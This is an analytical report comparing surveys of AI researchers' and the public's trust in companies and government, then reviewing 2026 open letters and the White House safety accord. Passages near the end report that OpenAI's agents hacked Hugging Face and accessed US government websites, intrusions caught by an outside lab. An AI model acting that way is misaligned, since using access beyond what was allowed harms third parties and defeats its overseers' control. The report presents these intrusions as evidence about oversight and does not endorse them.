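| Amazon | 0.88 | 1.24 |
| US military | 0.73 | 1.56 |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Chinese government | 0.38 | not asked |

The public rated their confidence in each organisation to manage AI, except for the military, which they rated on confidence in it to develop AI. The researchers' score for the US military comes from the 56 researchers who rated it and did their research in the United States.

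No company scored as high as 2, which meant "a fair amount" of trust. OpenAI scored highest among the companies. It had begun as a non-profit and had announced only six months earlier that it would become partly for-profit, so some researchers may still have been rating it as a non-profit. Zhang and colleagues note that the most trusted organisations, which were scientific bodies, play a fairly small part in developing AI. That may be one reason people trust them, since organisations without products or armies have had few chances to lose people's trust.

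The paper's overall trust scores for technology companies, 0.98 from researchers and 1.33 from the public, greatly exaggerate how much less researchers trusted them. The researchers' score averages their ratings of ten named companies, including Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, which each scored below 0.7. The public rated "tech companies" in general. For the five American companies that both groups rated by name, the averages were close, at 1.06 for researchers and 1.16 for the public. Researchers differed mainly in distinguishing more sharply between companies. They rated Microsoft 0.85 points above Facebook, compared with a gap of 0.33 points among the public.

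(The paper also combines the public's answers about developing and managing AI into one score per company. Facebook's combined score, 0.78, is lower than both of the scores it should average, 0.85 and 0.91, so the table uses the separate scores.)

Researchers and the public disagreed most about the military. The US military was among the organisations that Americans trusted most, while researchers working in the United States gave it less than half the public's score. In the same survey, 59 percent of researchers supported Google's decision not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse images, and 9 percent opposed it. This suggests that many of these researchers did not always see government as the natural check on companies.

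### Little difference by employer

Zhang and colleagues also split the scores by workplace. Averaged across the seven Western companies, academics gave 1.20 and industry researchers gave 1.09, so the people who worked in industry trusted these companies slightly less. The scores for individual companies went both ways:

| Company | Academics | Industry researchers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.55 | 1.21 |
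| Microsoft | 1.41 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind | 1.41 | 1.39 |
| Google | 1.40 | 1.25 |
| Apple | 1.18 | 0.87 |
| Amazon | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Facebook | 0.56 | 0.74 |

Between 19 and 38 industry researchers rated each of these companies, so chance could easily explain most of the differences. The team also ran a regression on the ratings of all 21 organisations to separate the effects of several characteristics, and found no significant effect of working in academia or industry. Where researchers had studied mattered more. Those with a first degree from China gave Western companies an average of 1.56 and Chinese companies 1.29, while those with a first degree from the United States gave averages of 1.16 and 0.46.

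The regression is weak evidence about trust in companies, because more than half of the organisations in it were governments, militaries, and international or scientific bodies. Some respondents also worked in both sectors and were counted in both groups, which would make any difference between the groups harder to detect.

Naming specific companies probably matters more. Someone at Google who rated Facebook, Amazon and Baidu was rating competitors, so even strong loyalty to an employer would barely affect the industry average. A question about "U.S. companies", like the one Pew asked later, includes the respondent's own employer if it is American.

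### How Pew found its experts

No complete list of AI experts in the United States exists, so the Pew Research Center surveyed authors and speakers from 21 AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024. It identified 8,377 who seemed to live in the country and found email addresses for 7,933. Between August and October 2024, 1,013 answered the survey, about 13 percent of those invited.

The first few hundred invitations brought in very few responses. Pew paused until the autumn term began, hoping that academics would be easier to reach, and tested whether a $25 gift card would increase responses. It then offered the card to everyone. Waiting for the term to start may also have raised the proportion of academics in the sample.

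The conferences covered a much wider range of people than the earlier surveys of researchers did. They included NeurIPS and a leading academic conference on fairness and accountability, as well as the AI in Finance Summit New York, an AI hardware summit and a healthcare event. A company expert in this survey might be a scientist who publishes papers or an executive who gave a talk at a trade show, and an academic might build models or study the harm models do. Some of the difference between the sectors could therefore come from what people work on.

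Pew did not weight the experts' answers because nobody knows the true make-up of the profession. McClain and colleagues state that the results describe only the 1,013 experts who responded.

Pew surveyed the public very differently, questioning 5,410 adults from 12 to 18 August 2024 from a panel that it recruits by writing to randomly chosen addresses. It weighted their answers to match the adult population by sex, race, education, party and other characteristics. The margin of error was 1.6 percentage points. Of the panel members Pew contacted, 91 percent took part, but the response rate falls to 3 percent after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. Weighting corrects for some of those losses, but not for differences that Pew doesn't measure.

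### The 21-point gap

Pew asked how much confidence people had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". Respondents could answer a great deal, quite a bit, some, not too much, none or not sure. "Little or no confidence" combines "not too much" and "none".

| Group in 2024 | Little or no confidence in US companies |
|---|---|
| Experts at colleges and universities | 60% |
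| Experts at private companies | 39% |
| All experts | 55% |
| US adults | 59% |

The sector gap of 21 percentage points is close to the 24-point gap that Michael and colleagues found among language researchers in 2022. But most industry respondents in the 2022 survey thought private firms had too much influence on their field, while a minority of Pew's company experts lacked confidence in companies.

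The answer options could explain part of this. In the 2022 survey, anyone with an opinion had to agree or disagree, whereas Pew let people say they had "some" confidence. A company scientist with mixed feelings might have weakly agreed in 2022 and chosen "some" in 2024. Company staff may also worry more about their employers' influence on science than about how responsibly those employers behave.

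The other 61 percent of company experts included people who had only "some" confidence in companies and people who weren't sure, so not all of them trusted companies. Among the public, 32 percent had at least some confidence in companies, but only 8 percent had quite a bit or a great deal.

The overall figures suggest the rough ratio of academics to company experts in Pew's sample. Pew surveyed too few experts at non-profits, in government or in self-employment to report their answers separately. If those experts answered like the average expert, the total of 55 percent is a weighted average of the academics' 60 percent and the company experts' 39 percent, which implies about three academics for every company expert. A sample with a larger share of company experts would have given a lower total.

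An estimated 700 academics and a little over 200 company experts took part, so the gap between the two groups has a margin of error of 7 or 8 percentage points. The gap is too large to be explained by chance in who was sampled. This calculation assumes that the people who answered resemble the 87 percent who didn't, which nobody can check.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers from around the world about named companies, whereas Pew surveyed a wider group of Americans about companies in general. Those differences could have produced the gap even if nobody changed their mind. Academics and company researchers may also have grown apart between 2019 and 2024, as a few companies came to dominate AI.

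### Experts and the public

Academics distrusted companies about as much as the public did, which is somewhat surprising because experts were far more positive about AI in general. McClain and colleagues found that 56 percent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public, and 76 percent of experts thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24 percent of the public. Experts did share some of the public's specific worries, such as bias and inaccurate information.

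Many experts were therefore hopeful about AI but doubtful about the companies that make it. At least 11 percent of experts (56 + 55 − 100) both expected AI to have a positive effect on the country and lacked confidence in companies, and the true proportion was probably much higher. Much of the public may instead have distrusted companies as part of a general dislike of AI.

Some company experts were critical of their own industry. Pew held follow-up interviews with 30 of the respondents, and one who worked at a private company said that companies had "a ton of responsibility" but didn't think this counted for as much when they decided what to build and how quickly to release it.

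### What the answers about government rule out

Pew Research Center also asked how much confidence people had in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Among experts, 53 percent had little or none, and those at universities had similar views to those at companies (*Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, 2025).

Academics did not rate the government more harshly than company experts did, so the sector gap has something to do with companies in particular. If academics were harsher judges in general, more suspicious of any powerful institution, or inclined to avoid the positive end of every scale, they should have rated the government more harshly too. The same result counts against the idea that company experts are simply more trusting people.

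Academics could still be more suspicious of institutions in general if they were also more favourable to government, perhaps because of their politics. The two tendencies would cancel out in their answers about government, so they would look harsher than company staff only on companies. The result also doesn't show whether working at a company makes people trust companies or whether people who already trust them are more likely to take the job.

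Overall, 53 percent of experts doubted the government. If the share was similar in both sectors, academics would have been somewhat more doubtful of companies (60 percent) than of government, and company experts clearly more doubtful of government than of companies (39 percent).

### The public in February 2026

Pew asked the public both questions again in February 2026, surveying 5,119 adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that distrust of companies remained at 59 percent, while distrust of the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 62 to 67 percent.

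Each survey has a margin of error of 1.6 points, so actual distrust of companies could have risen or fallen by about 2 points. The detailed answers in the Gottfried and colleagues report hardly changed either. The proportion with "not too much" confidence went from 39 to 38 percent, and the proportion with none from 20 to 21 percent. Public confidence in the companies did not grow even though the proportion of adults who used chatbots rose from 33 to 49 percent over the same period, although Pew changed the wording of the chatbot question slightly.

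The steady total hides large changes within each party:

| Little or no confidence | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In US companies, all adults | 59% | 59% |
| Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| Democrats | 59% | 65% |
| In the US government, all adults | 62% | 67% |
| Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| Democrats | 54% | 74% |

In 2024, Republicans and Democrats (including people who lean towards each party) had nearly identical views of companies. By 2026 they were 12 points apart, but the overall figure had barely changed because the two parties moved in opposite directions.

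Republicans became more confident in the government between the surveys and Democrats much less confident, probably because Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president. Opinions of companies moved in the same directions, but less. Perhaps people had come to associate AI companies with the new administration, though Pew's questions don't test this. The 59 percent are probably not a fixed group of sceptics, because some people are likely to have joined the group and others to have left it.

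Pew surveyed only the public in 2026, so these results don't show whether academics and company experts have moved closer together or further apart.

### Doubting companies and government

Pew found that most Americans doubted the government as well as AI companies. Its results therefore don't justify citing distrust of companies as support for more public control of AI, as campaigners sometimes do.

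In 2026, 59 percent of adults lacked confidence in companies and 67 percent lacked confidence in the government. These figures add up to 126 percent, so at least 26 percent of adults lacked confidence in both, and as many as 59 percent could have. So at least 44 percent of the adults who lacked confidence in companies (26 out of 59), and possibly all of them, also lacked confidence in the government. Among experts in 2024, the overlap was between 8 and 53 percent of the whole group, a range too wide to be much use.

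Pew also set different standards in the two questions, asking whether companies would act responsibly and whether the government would regulate effectively. A respondent could give the same low answer to both because they think well-meaning officials know too little about AI to write good rules and knowledgeable companies put profit first.

Some people doubt the government's ability to regulate AI but still want regulation. In 2024, about six in ten adults and 56 percent of experts worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far. Given how many adults also doubted that the government would regulate AI well, at least a fifth of the public must have held both views. One university expert whom Pew interviewed said of members of Congress that "they don't understand it at all" and doubted that they could bring in enough people who did, but still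 thought regulation was very important.

Regulation is also a much weaker form of control than ownership. A person who wants safety rules for OpenAI may not want the government to run it or to decide what ChatGPT can say. Neither of Pew's questions covers this difference, but other pollsters have asked more directly about companies' power.

Pew's two confidence questions also did not offer a third option, such as an independent scientific body. Machine-learning researchers in 2019 would probably have chosen that option, since they gave such bodies more than twice the score they gave the US government. The public did not favour any group this strongly in 2018. Its highest score, 1.56 out of 3, went to both the US military and university researchers, and was below the level for "a fair amount" of confidence.

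## What AI executives and employees said in 2026 about concentrated control

Surveys reach few of the people who run the leading AI companies or work on their most advanced models. But in the summer and autumn of 2026, many of them took public positions in interviews, open letters and an agreement signed at the White House. People may say different things in public than in an anonymous survey, and most of those who spoke had a commercial interest in the outcome.

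### Sam Altman's warning

On 23 August 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the podcaster David Senra that he worried about a handful of companies or people controlling AI and leaving everyone else without a say. "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," he said (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*).

Altman also worried that AI could escape human control. But he thought fear of this could lead to concentrated control, because frightened people might decide, "We should trade off a lot of liberty for safety". For example, a government might let only a few licensed companies build powerful models. Fewer people could then misuse such models, but those few companies would control the technology.

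Wheatley thinks Altman was almost certainly referring to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has called for more government regulation. Amodei had warned in June that his company's Mythos model could do serious damage to banks and infrastructure in the wrong hands. Rules that keep dangerous models from criminals also tend to keep them from small companies and independent researchers, so how much concentration is worth accepting depends largely on how dangerous the models are.

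Altman's remedy was vague. He said that "Society and the model will evolve together", which Wheatley takes to mean that society's choices, rather than the wishes of some companies, should steer AI. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* also describes him as opposed to government regulation and in favour of open models, though it quotes him on neither. Neither article reports him proposing a way for the public to overrule OpenAI, such as a regulator or seats on its board. Without one, people can influence the company mainly by choosing whether to use its products.

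Altman also runs one of the companies he was warning about. OpenAI released two open-weight models in 2025, while Anthropic has released none, but OpenAI keeps its most powerful models closed. Altman's warning may still be right, but it is less convincing because it required little sacrifice from him. The regulation he objected to would have restricted OpenAI, and the person he seemed to be criticising was a competitor.

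### The letter in favour of open models

A month earlier, on 24 July, a group of 25 companies and organisations had published Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mistral, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the non-profit Linux Foundation.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reports that the signatories asked the US government to avoid "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models". Four days earlier, news came out that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, although the letter does not directly mention China. The signatories accepted that people sometimes extract value from closed models unlawfully, presumably by training new models on the closed models' answers. They wanted narrow legal remedies for this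 instead of sweeping restrictions on the technique.

The signatories argued that open models help start-ups, speed up innovation and keep the United States ahead. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that "the world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models." According to the software developer Simon Willison's summary, the signatories also pointed out that closed models are not automatically safe, since people can breach or misuse them (Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*). This is a fair point, but it leaves out that a developer cannot recall an open model, unlike a closed one, after somebody finds a dangerous use for it.

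The signatories' argument fits their business interests. Tom's Hardware notes that none of the first 25 sold access to a closed frontier model. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and less than six weeks later it agreed to buy Hugging Face.

The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing from the letter and would gain most from a crackdown on open models. Within days, Google and OpenAI had signed it, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), but Anthropic had not. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories. Signing did not commit a company to publishing anything, so Google and OpenAI could support open models while still offering mostly closed ones.

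If the government did as the letter asked, users could keep running and adapting any model a developer published, but developers would still decide which models to train and release.

### The letter asking for a way to slow down

On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that leading companies could be close to automating AI research, which might speed up progress beyond society's ability to understand or control the results. They wanted the "option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026) so that people could deal with new risks and strengthen oversight, but they did not ask for an immediate pause.

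They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. A company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its rivals, so each has a reason to keep going even if all would prefer to slow down. The companies could agree to slow down together, but only if each could check that the others were complying.

The signatories included Amodei, his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger thezvi.

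The letter is about speed, and it leaves open who would decide to slow down. A government could order a slowdown, or the companies could agree to one under government supervision. Either way, the same companies would keep their models, chips and customers.

Scott (2026) argues that the two letters point towards the same future, in which open models embed AI throughout society and a small group of companies becomes indispensable to defining the dangers of frontier models and writing the rules for them. He makes the argument in *Big Tech's Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, an opinion article for the news site Truthout. Governments probably would depend on the companies' knowledge, at least at first. But a government that could order OpenAI to stop training a model would have far more control over the company than it has now, so whether Scott's prediction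 came true would depend on how officials used such powers.

OpenAI supported both letters, and their aims are compatible, because a government could allow people to download today's models and still slow down research on the next ones. The aims would conflict if developers published models that can do AI research on their own, because anyone with enough computing power could then continue the research outside the agreement.

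### Counting signatures

A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* signatory list made on the day of publication has 1,134 entries, 867 of them named and 267 anonymous. Thezvi reported 1,224 signatories the next day, and Scott reported more than 1,300 by September.

People chose whether to sign, so these numbers can't show what share of the workforce agreed. Dividing 1,300 by the companies' total staff would give only the share who signed, and some of the others may never have seen the letter or may have agreed but disliked the wording.

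Signing was also fairly safe for many employees. Those at Anthropic, for example, were agreeing with their chief executive. The letter is therefore little evidence of conflict between staff and management, although nearly a quarter of the first-day signatories withheld their names.

An earlier letter was much more critical of employers. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, wrote that AI companies had "strong financial incentives" to limit oversight, The Spokesman-Review reported. They argued that without effective government oversight, current and former staff were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable, but that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies.

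According to The Hill, the 13 asked companies not to sign or enforce agreements that ban criticism about risks, and to support a culture of open criticism. They thought ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it mainly covers illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was legal. OpenAI replied that it agreed with the call for government regulation, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to ‘human extinction’*. That reply is hard to reconcile with the opposition to regulation that journalists attributed to Altman two years later.

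The 13 signatories in 2024 accused their employers of silencing people, while the more than 1,300 in 2026 asked for something their employers supported, so the increase does not mean that a hundred times as many employees had become worried. The 2024 letter is arguably more informative about who controls AI, because it describes how companies can prevent outsiders from learning what happens inside them.

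Resignations are harder still to interpret, because people also leave companies for money, new projects or personal reasons. Many critics nonetheless saw the departures of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike from OpenAI in 2024 as a rebuke to its leaders. Even a resignation that is clearly a protest isn't evidence of what the remaining staff think.

### The accord signed at the White House

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, which he ordered federal agencies to use that day.

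Zuckerberg came up with the idea, discussed it with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before, and then circulated a draft, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Huang helped gather support. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but their companies did not sign.

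The accord describes four layers of safety controls (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It originally had no deadlines. In early December the six companies agreed on dates with a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Layer | What it should do | Date agreed in December |
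|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
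| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the other three and make sure that problems get fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards. The accord says that turning these steps into law may eventually make sense, but it creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". The December dates are voluntary, though they make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

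None of the four layers limits concentration of control. A company could comply with all four and still refuse to supply a competitor, raise prices, or decide by itself which political questions its model will answer.

### Why critics call it self-regulation

Each company hires its own auditor, and the auditor reports to a committee of that company's board. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the reports or can punish a company for what they contain. Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that broke the agreement but did not say what these would be.

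Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, so paying for an audit doesn't necessarily make it worthless. But American law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited, and a public body inspects the auditors. The AI auditors would check controls the companies designed, against standards the companies also set.

Three of the signatories had already started writing common standards in private. Görgen reports that representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have met since July to set up a body provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and plan to launch it by early 2027. Its work would include defining how companies report incidents. Altman told OpenAI staff that the companies would have to create the body themselves, without the government. This seems hard to reconcile with his warning in August about a few companies controlling AI.

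Even people who like the accord describe it as self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a blog post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) says it is in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulatory standard. People disagree about whether self-regulation is enough.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), an Associated Press article, includes interviews with two academics at the University of Southern California. Shri Narayanan, a professor of engineering, said the accord was intended to balance regulation with room for innovation, while Robin Jia, a computer scientist, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between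 developers would reduce the risks. The Associated Press also noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised to.

According to Görgen's account of a New York Times report, OpenAI employees warned managers that the company was not monitoring new models adequately during tests. Managers replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. Months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The employees said Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, was responsible for day-to-day security decisions.

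If this account is right, OpenAI had people who noticed the problem but could not make managers act on it. A second internal team might be ignored in the same way. An outside auditor who reports directly to the board could do better, provided the board is willing to delay a profitable product, and the accord relies heavily on that willingness.

### The case for private leadership

The companies and their supporters have several arguments for leaving them in charge, the first of which is expertise. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump told reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. Developers do know a great deal about their models that outsiders don't, and they sometimes act on what they learn. OpenAI, for example, halted the rollout of a new model over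 safety concerns the day before the accord with the White House.

Companies' expertise is a good reason to involve them in testing their models, but it doesn't justify making them the only testers, because they can still miss what their models do. OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-2026. Görgen reports that OpenAI missed these intrusions and that researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found them.

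Speed is a better argument for the voluntary accord. Six competitors signed it about a week after Zuckerberg and Johnson discussed the idea at dinner, while Congress remained at an impasse. Johnson said technological progress had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete. A detailed law could become obsolete too, and it would be harder to correct than a voluntary standard. But the companies could agree so quickly partly because the document had no penalties and, at first, no deadlines.

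Private investors have far outspent governments on AI, and they will bear much of the loss if the technology disappoints. A public laboratory probably couldn't have built several competing frontier models by 2026. But paying for a technology doesn't usually give a company the right to decide whether it is safe. Aircraft manufacturers, for example, pay to develop their planes, but governments decide whether the planes may carry passengers.

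Distrust of the state is the hardest of these arguments to answer. A government that controlled frontier models could use them for surveillance or war, and it already has powers that no company has, such as the power to arrest people. Even a government safety agency may not be independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US government's AI safety centre, formally an independent part of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A president with influence over the centre could have it treat friendly companies leniently or create difficulties for others.

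However, the government is directly involved in the accord. The president signed it, and his director of national intelligence chairs the task force that agreed on the deadlines. Someone who distrusts both companies and politicians would probably prefer a regulator that is legally independent of both.

The executives disagree about how much to leave to companies. Huang said after the White House meeting that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". Amodei said that how to address the risks was still under discussion. The day before he signed the accord, he had taken suggestions for a bill on catastrophic AI risks to John Thune, the Senate majority leader.

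## Why academics and industry staff answer differently

In both surveys that published percentages for each sector, academics were more critical of companies than industry staff were, by 24 percentage points in 2022 and 21 in 2024. One possible reason is that company staff have seen good safeguards from the inside, in which case outsiders may be too suspicious. Staff may also be afraid to criticise their employers, which would mean the surveys understate how many specialists are critical of companies.

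### The results side by side

| Survey | Question | Measures | Respondents | Academics | Industry staff | Sector gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers, 2019 | Trust in companies to shape AI in the public's best interests (average score for seven Western companies, 0 to 3) | Trust | 524 | 1.20 | 1.09 | Academics slightly more trusting |
| Language researchers, 2022 | Private firms have too much influence on the field | Influence | 327 | 82% | 58% | 24 points |
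| AI researchers worldwide, 2024 | The technology industry plays too big a role in setting research priorities | Influence | 4,260 | No figure in the paper's text | No figure in the paper's text | Unknown |
| AI experts in the US, 2024 | Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Trust | 1,013 | 60% | 39% | 21 points |

The gaps of 24 and 21 points may have different causes, because someone can think both that Google steers too much research and that it handles AI responsibly.

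Pew's other questions help to show how much of its gap is about companies in particular. McClain and colleagues broke down several of them by sector:

| AI experts who | Universities | Companies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have little or no confidence in US companies | 60% | 39% | 21 points |
| Have little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI | 56% | 48% | 8 points |
| Expect AI to have a negative effect on the country | 17% | 10% | 7 points |
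| Are more excited than concerned about AI | 45% | 54% | 9 points |
| Think AI designers take little account of Black adults' views | 52% | 50% | 2 points |

Academics were 8 points more doubtful of government than industry staff were, a difference right at the margin of error, though Pew describes the two sectors' views as similar. General suspicion of institutions could therefore explain part of the 21-point gap on companies. Academics were also a little gloomier about AI as a whole. If a general difference in outlook adds about 8 points to any such question, roughly 13 of the 21 points are specific to companies. This estimate is crude, but it suggests that any good explanation has to involve companies themselves.

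### How the mix of respondents changes the totals

When two groups disagree, the overall result depends on how many people from each group took part. Suppose that academics make up a share *w* of the respondents and industry staff make up the rest. The 2022 total is then

82*w* + 58(1 − *w*) = 58 + 24*w* percent

and Pew's is 39 + 21*w* percent.

| Academics' share | 2022: too much influence | Pew 2024: little or no confidence |
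|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 39% |
| One-third | 66% | 46% |
| Half | 70% | 49.5% |
| About three-quarters (as in both samples) | 76% | 55% |
| All | 82% | 60% |

The 2022 survey would show a majority whatever the mix of academics and industry staff, although the figure of 58 percent comes from only 72 people. Pew's survey would show a majority only if academics made up at least 52.4 percent of the two groups. They made up 76 percent in Pew's sample, where 66 percent of all the experts worked at universities and 21 percent at companies.

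Nobody knows the right mix of academics and industry staff for a survey of AI experts. Among the new AI PhDs who went into either sector in the United States and Canada in 2024, one-third chose academia. With that mix, Pew would have found that 46 percent of experts lacked confidence in companies, too few to say that most experts distrust them.

Surveys of researchers may overrepresent academics even when the invitations don't. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues found that people who answered an emailed survey invitation were more likely to work in academia than people who ignored it. Reweighting can correct for this, but not for differences between the company employees who chose to reply and those who didn't.

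### Choosing an employer

People may take jobs at organisations they already trust. If so, PhD students who plan to join companies should already be less critical of them than students who plan to stay in universities, and joining should barely change their opinions.

Some evidence suggests that researchers choose employers by their values. In the 2019 survey, 31 percent said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. But autonomous weapons are an extreme case, and many who said they would resign might not actually do so.

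For *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning*, a 2016 master's dissertation at University College London, Sam Work asked 12 researchers from academia and industry why they worked where they did. They mostly talked about freedom and resources, such as data, computing power and colleagues. One had left a non-profit partly because it took military money. Another worked in industry despite "a certain sense of guilt about being part of a large corporation". So some people join companies they don't much admire, though a sample of 12 people recruited through each other's recommendations can't show how common this is.

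Early differences in trust probably don't explain the whole gap, based on a rough calculation using PhD students. In the 2022 survey, Michael and colleagues counted 32 percent of respondents as academic PhD students, or about 105 of the 240 academics. If those students later took company jobs at the rate typical of new AI PhDs, 70 to 80 of them did so, about as many as the whole industry group. If these future employees already agreed at the industry rate of 58 percent, about 93 percent of the other academics would have had to agree to bring the academic total to 82 percent. This is possible, but those academics would have been nearly unanimous on a question that many people consider controversial.

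People could also choose between academia and industry based on their research interests instead of trust. A student who loves training huge models has reason to join a company and not to mind its influence, whatever they think of its ethics. This would fit with what Jurowetzki and colleagues found, that deep-learning researchers were especially likely to move to companies, but neither survey published results by sector for people with the same research interests.

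### Becoming more like colleagues

A job may also change what people think. New employees hear the company's reasons for its decisions every day, make friends there, and often own shares. If these things affect their opinions, their views should move gradually toward the company's after they join, and perhaps back after they leave.

One company researcher whom Sam Work interviewed seemed to expect this change, describing "a phobia of slipping into being someone who cares about companies". That fear doesn't show that the researcher's views had changed, and they sounded as if they had resisted so far.

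Even academics may pick up companies' ways of thinking. Berman, Williams and Cohen (2024), in *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research*, interviewed 90 academics from six university research networks in the United States, Britain and Australia between May 2022 and March 2023. Some described their goals in terms of "scale" and "generalisability", meaning that many people would use their algorithms or datasets in many settings. The interviewers think these academics have absorbed technology firms' commercial logic. They may be right, but scientists valued general results long before technology firms existed, and the interviewers spoke to each person at only one point in their career.

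Neither explanation fits the 2019 results well. Researchers were also choosing employers and getting used to them in 2019, yet those at companies trusted Western companies no more than academics did. Perhaps both processes grew stronger as companies gained power. The 2019 survey may also have missed an existing gap, since employees were mostly rating competitors.

### Competition for computing power and credit

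Academics and companies compete for computing power, staff and attention, so academics may resent companies for winning. If so, the gap between their answers and industry staff's should be largest on questions about research, and academics with plenty of computing power should complain less.

The best evidence that academics feel this way comes from the interviews in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*. Between November 2022 and May 2023, Gururaja and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing (18 from academia and 8 from industry) for about an hour each. Many thought academics could no longer afford to build large systems. One feared that "we are building an upper class of AI", leaving most researchers to build on models they couldn't reproduce.

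Another participant recalled that everyone used to accept that Google's system would be better because it ran on the whole internet, and nobody expected academics to match it. Reviewers now expect academics to match it. A professor facing that expectation has good reason to think companies have too much influence, even if the companies behave well. The interviewees also felt that most researchers had lost control over how the field's basic tools work, since they get the software and models only after someone else has made the important decisions. In 2021, 46.7 percent of papers in the field's main archive cited Google's BERT.

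Interviewed researchers at large technology companies also felt short of computing power. One explained that "modern machine learning expands to fit the available compute." Academics, meanwhile, benefited from shared tools and models, which let new students start useful work in weeks instead of months and allowed some research groups to take on projects they could not otherwise have attempted.

An industry researcher compared the largest models to the particle collider at CERN, a machine that few could build but many could use. The interviewers point out that CERN is a public institution, unlike most developers of large models. Ownership may be central to the disagreement, because people who agree that the field needs a few enormous machines can still disagree about whether companies should own them.

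Universities and companies may also compete more in AI than in other sciences because the work is harder to divide between them. According to an article from MIT's Sloan business school, universities can find new drug targets at a reasonable cost and leave the clinical trials to companies, whereas a new version of ChatGPT has to build on the whole existing model.

Opinions may have hardened as competition intensified. Almost all of the 12 researchers interviewed in 2016 were unconcerned about companies hiring academics. Half said that universities had too few permanent jobs anyway, and most expected people to return when companies lost interest. These interviews, the lack of a gap in 2019 and the complaints of 2022 and 2023 are consistent with hardening opinions, but the groups and questions were too different to establish a trend.

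Competition explains the 2022 result better than it explains Pew's. Academics who are short of chips have a good reason to object to companies' influence on research, but no obvious reason to think companies use AI irresponsibly. Resentment could affect their answers to both questions, but academics and industry staff gave similar answers about training data in the UCL survey, which is evidence against this.

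### What company staff know

Company staff may be more confident because they can see tests, internal reviews and cancelled releases that outsiders never hear about. If this explains the gap, staff should trust their own employer more than its competitors, and people who know most about safeguards should be the most confident.

Working inside a company can make its influence look milder. One of the researchers interviewed in 2016 felt less pressure on the direction of their work in industry than in academia, where they always had to produce the next paper and apply for the next grant. A researcher with this experience might reasonably reject the claim that companies have too much influence, since universities and funding bodies influence research too.

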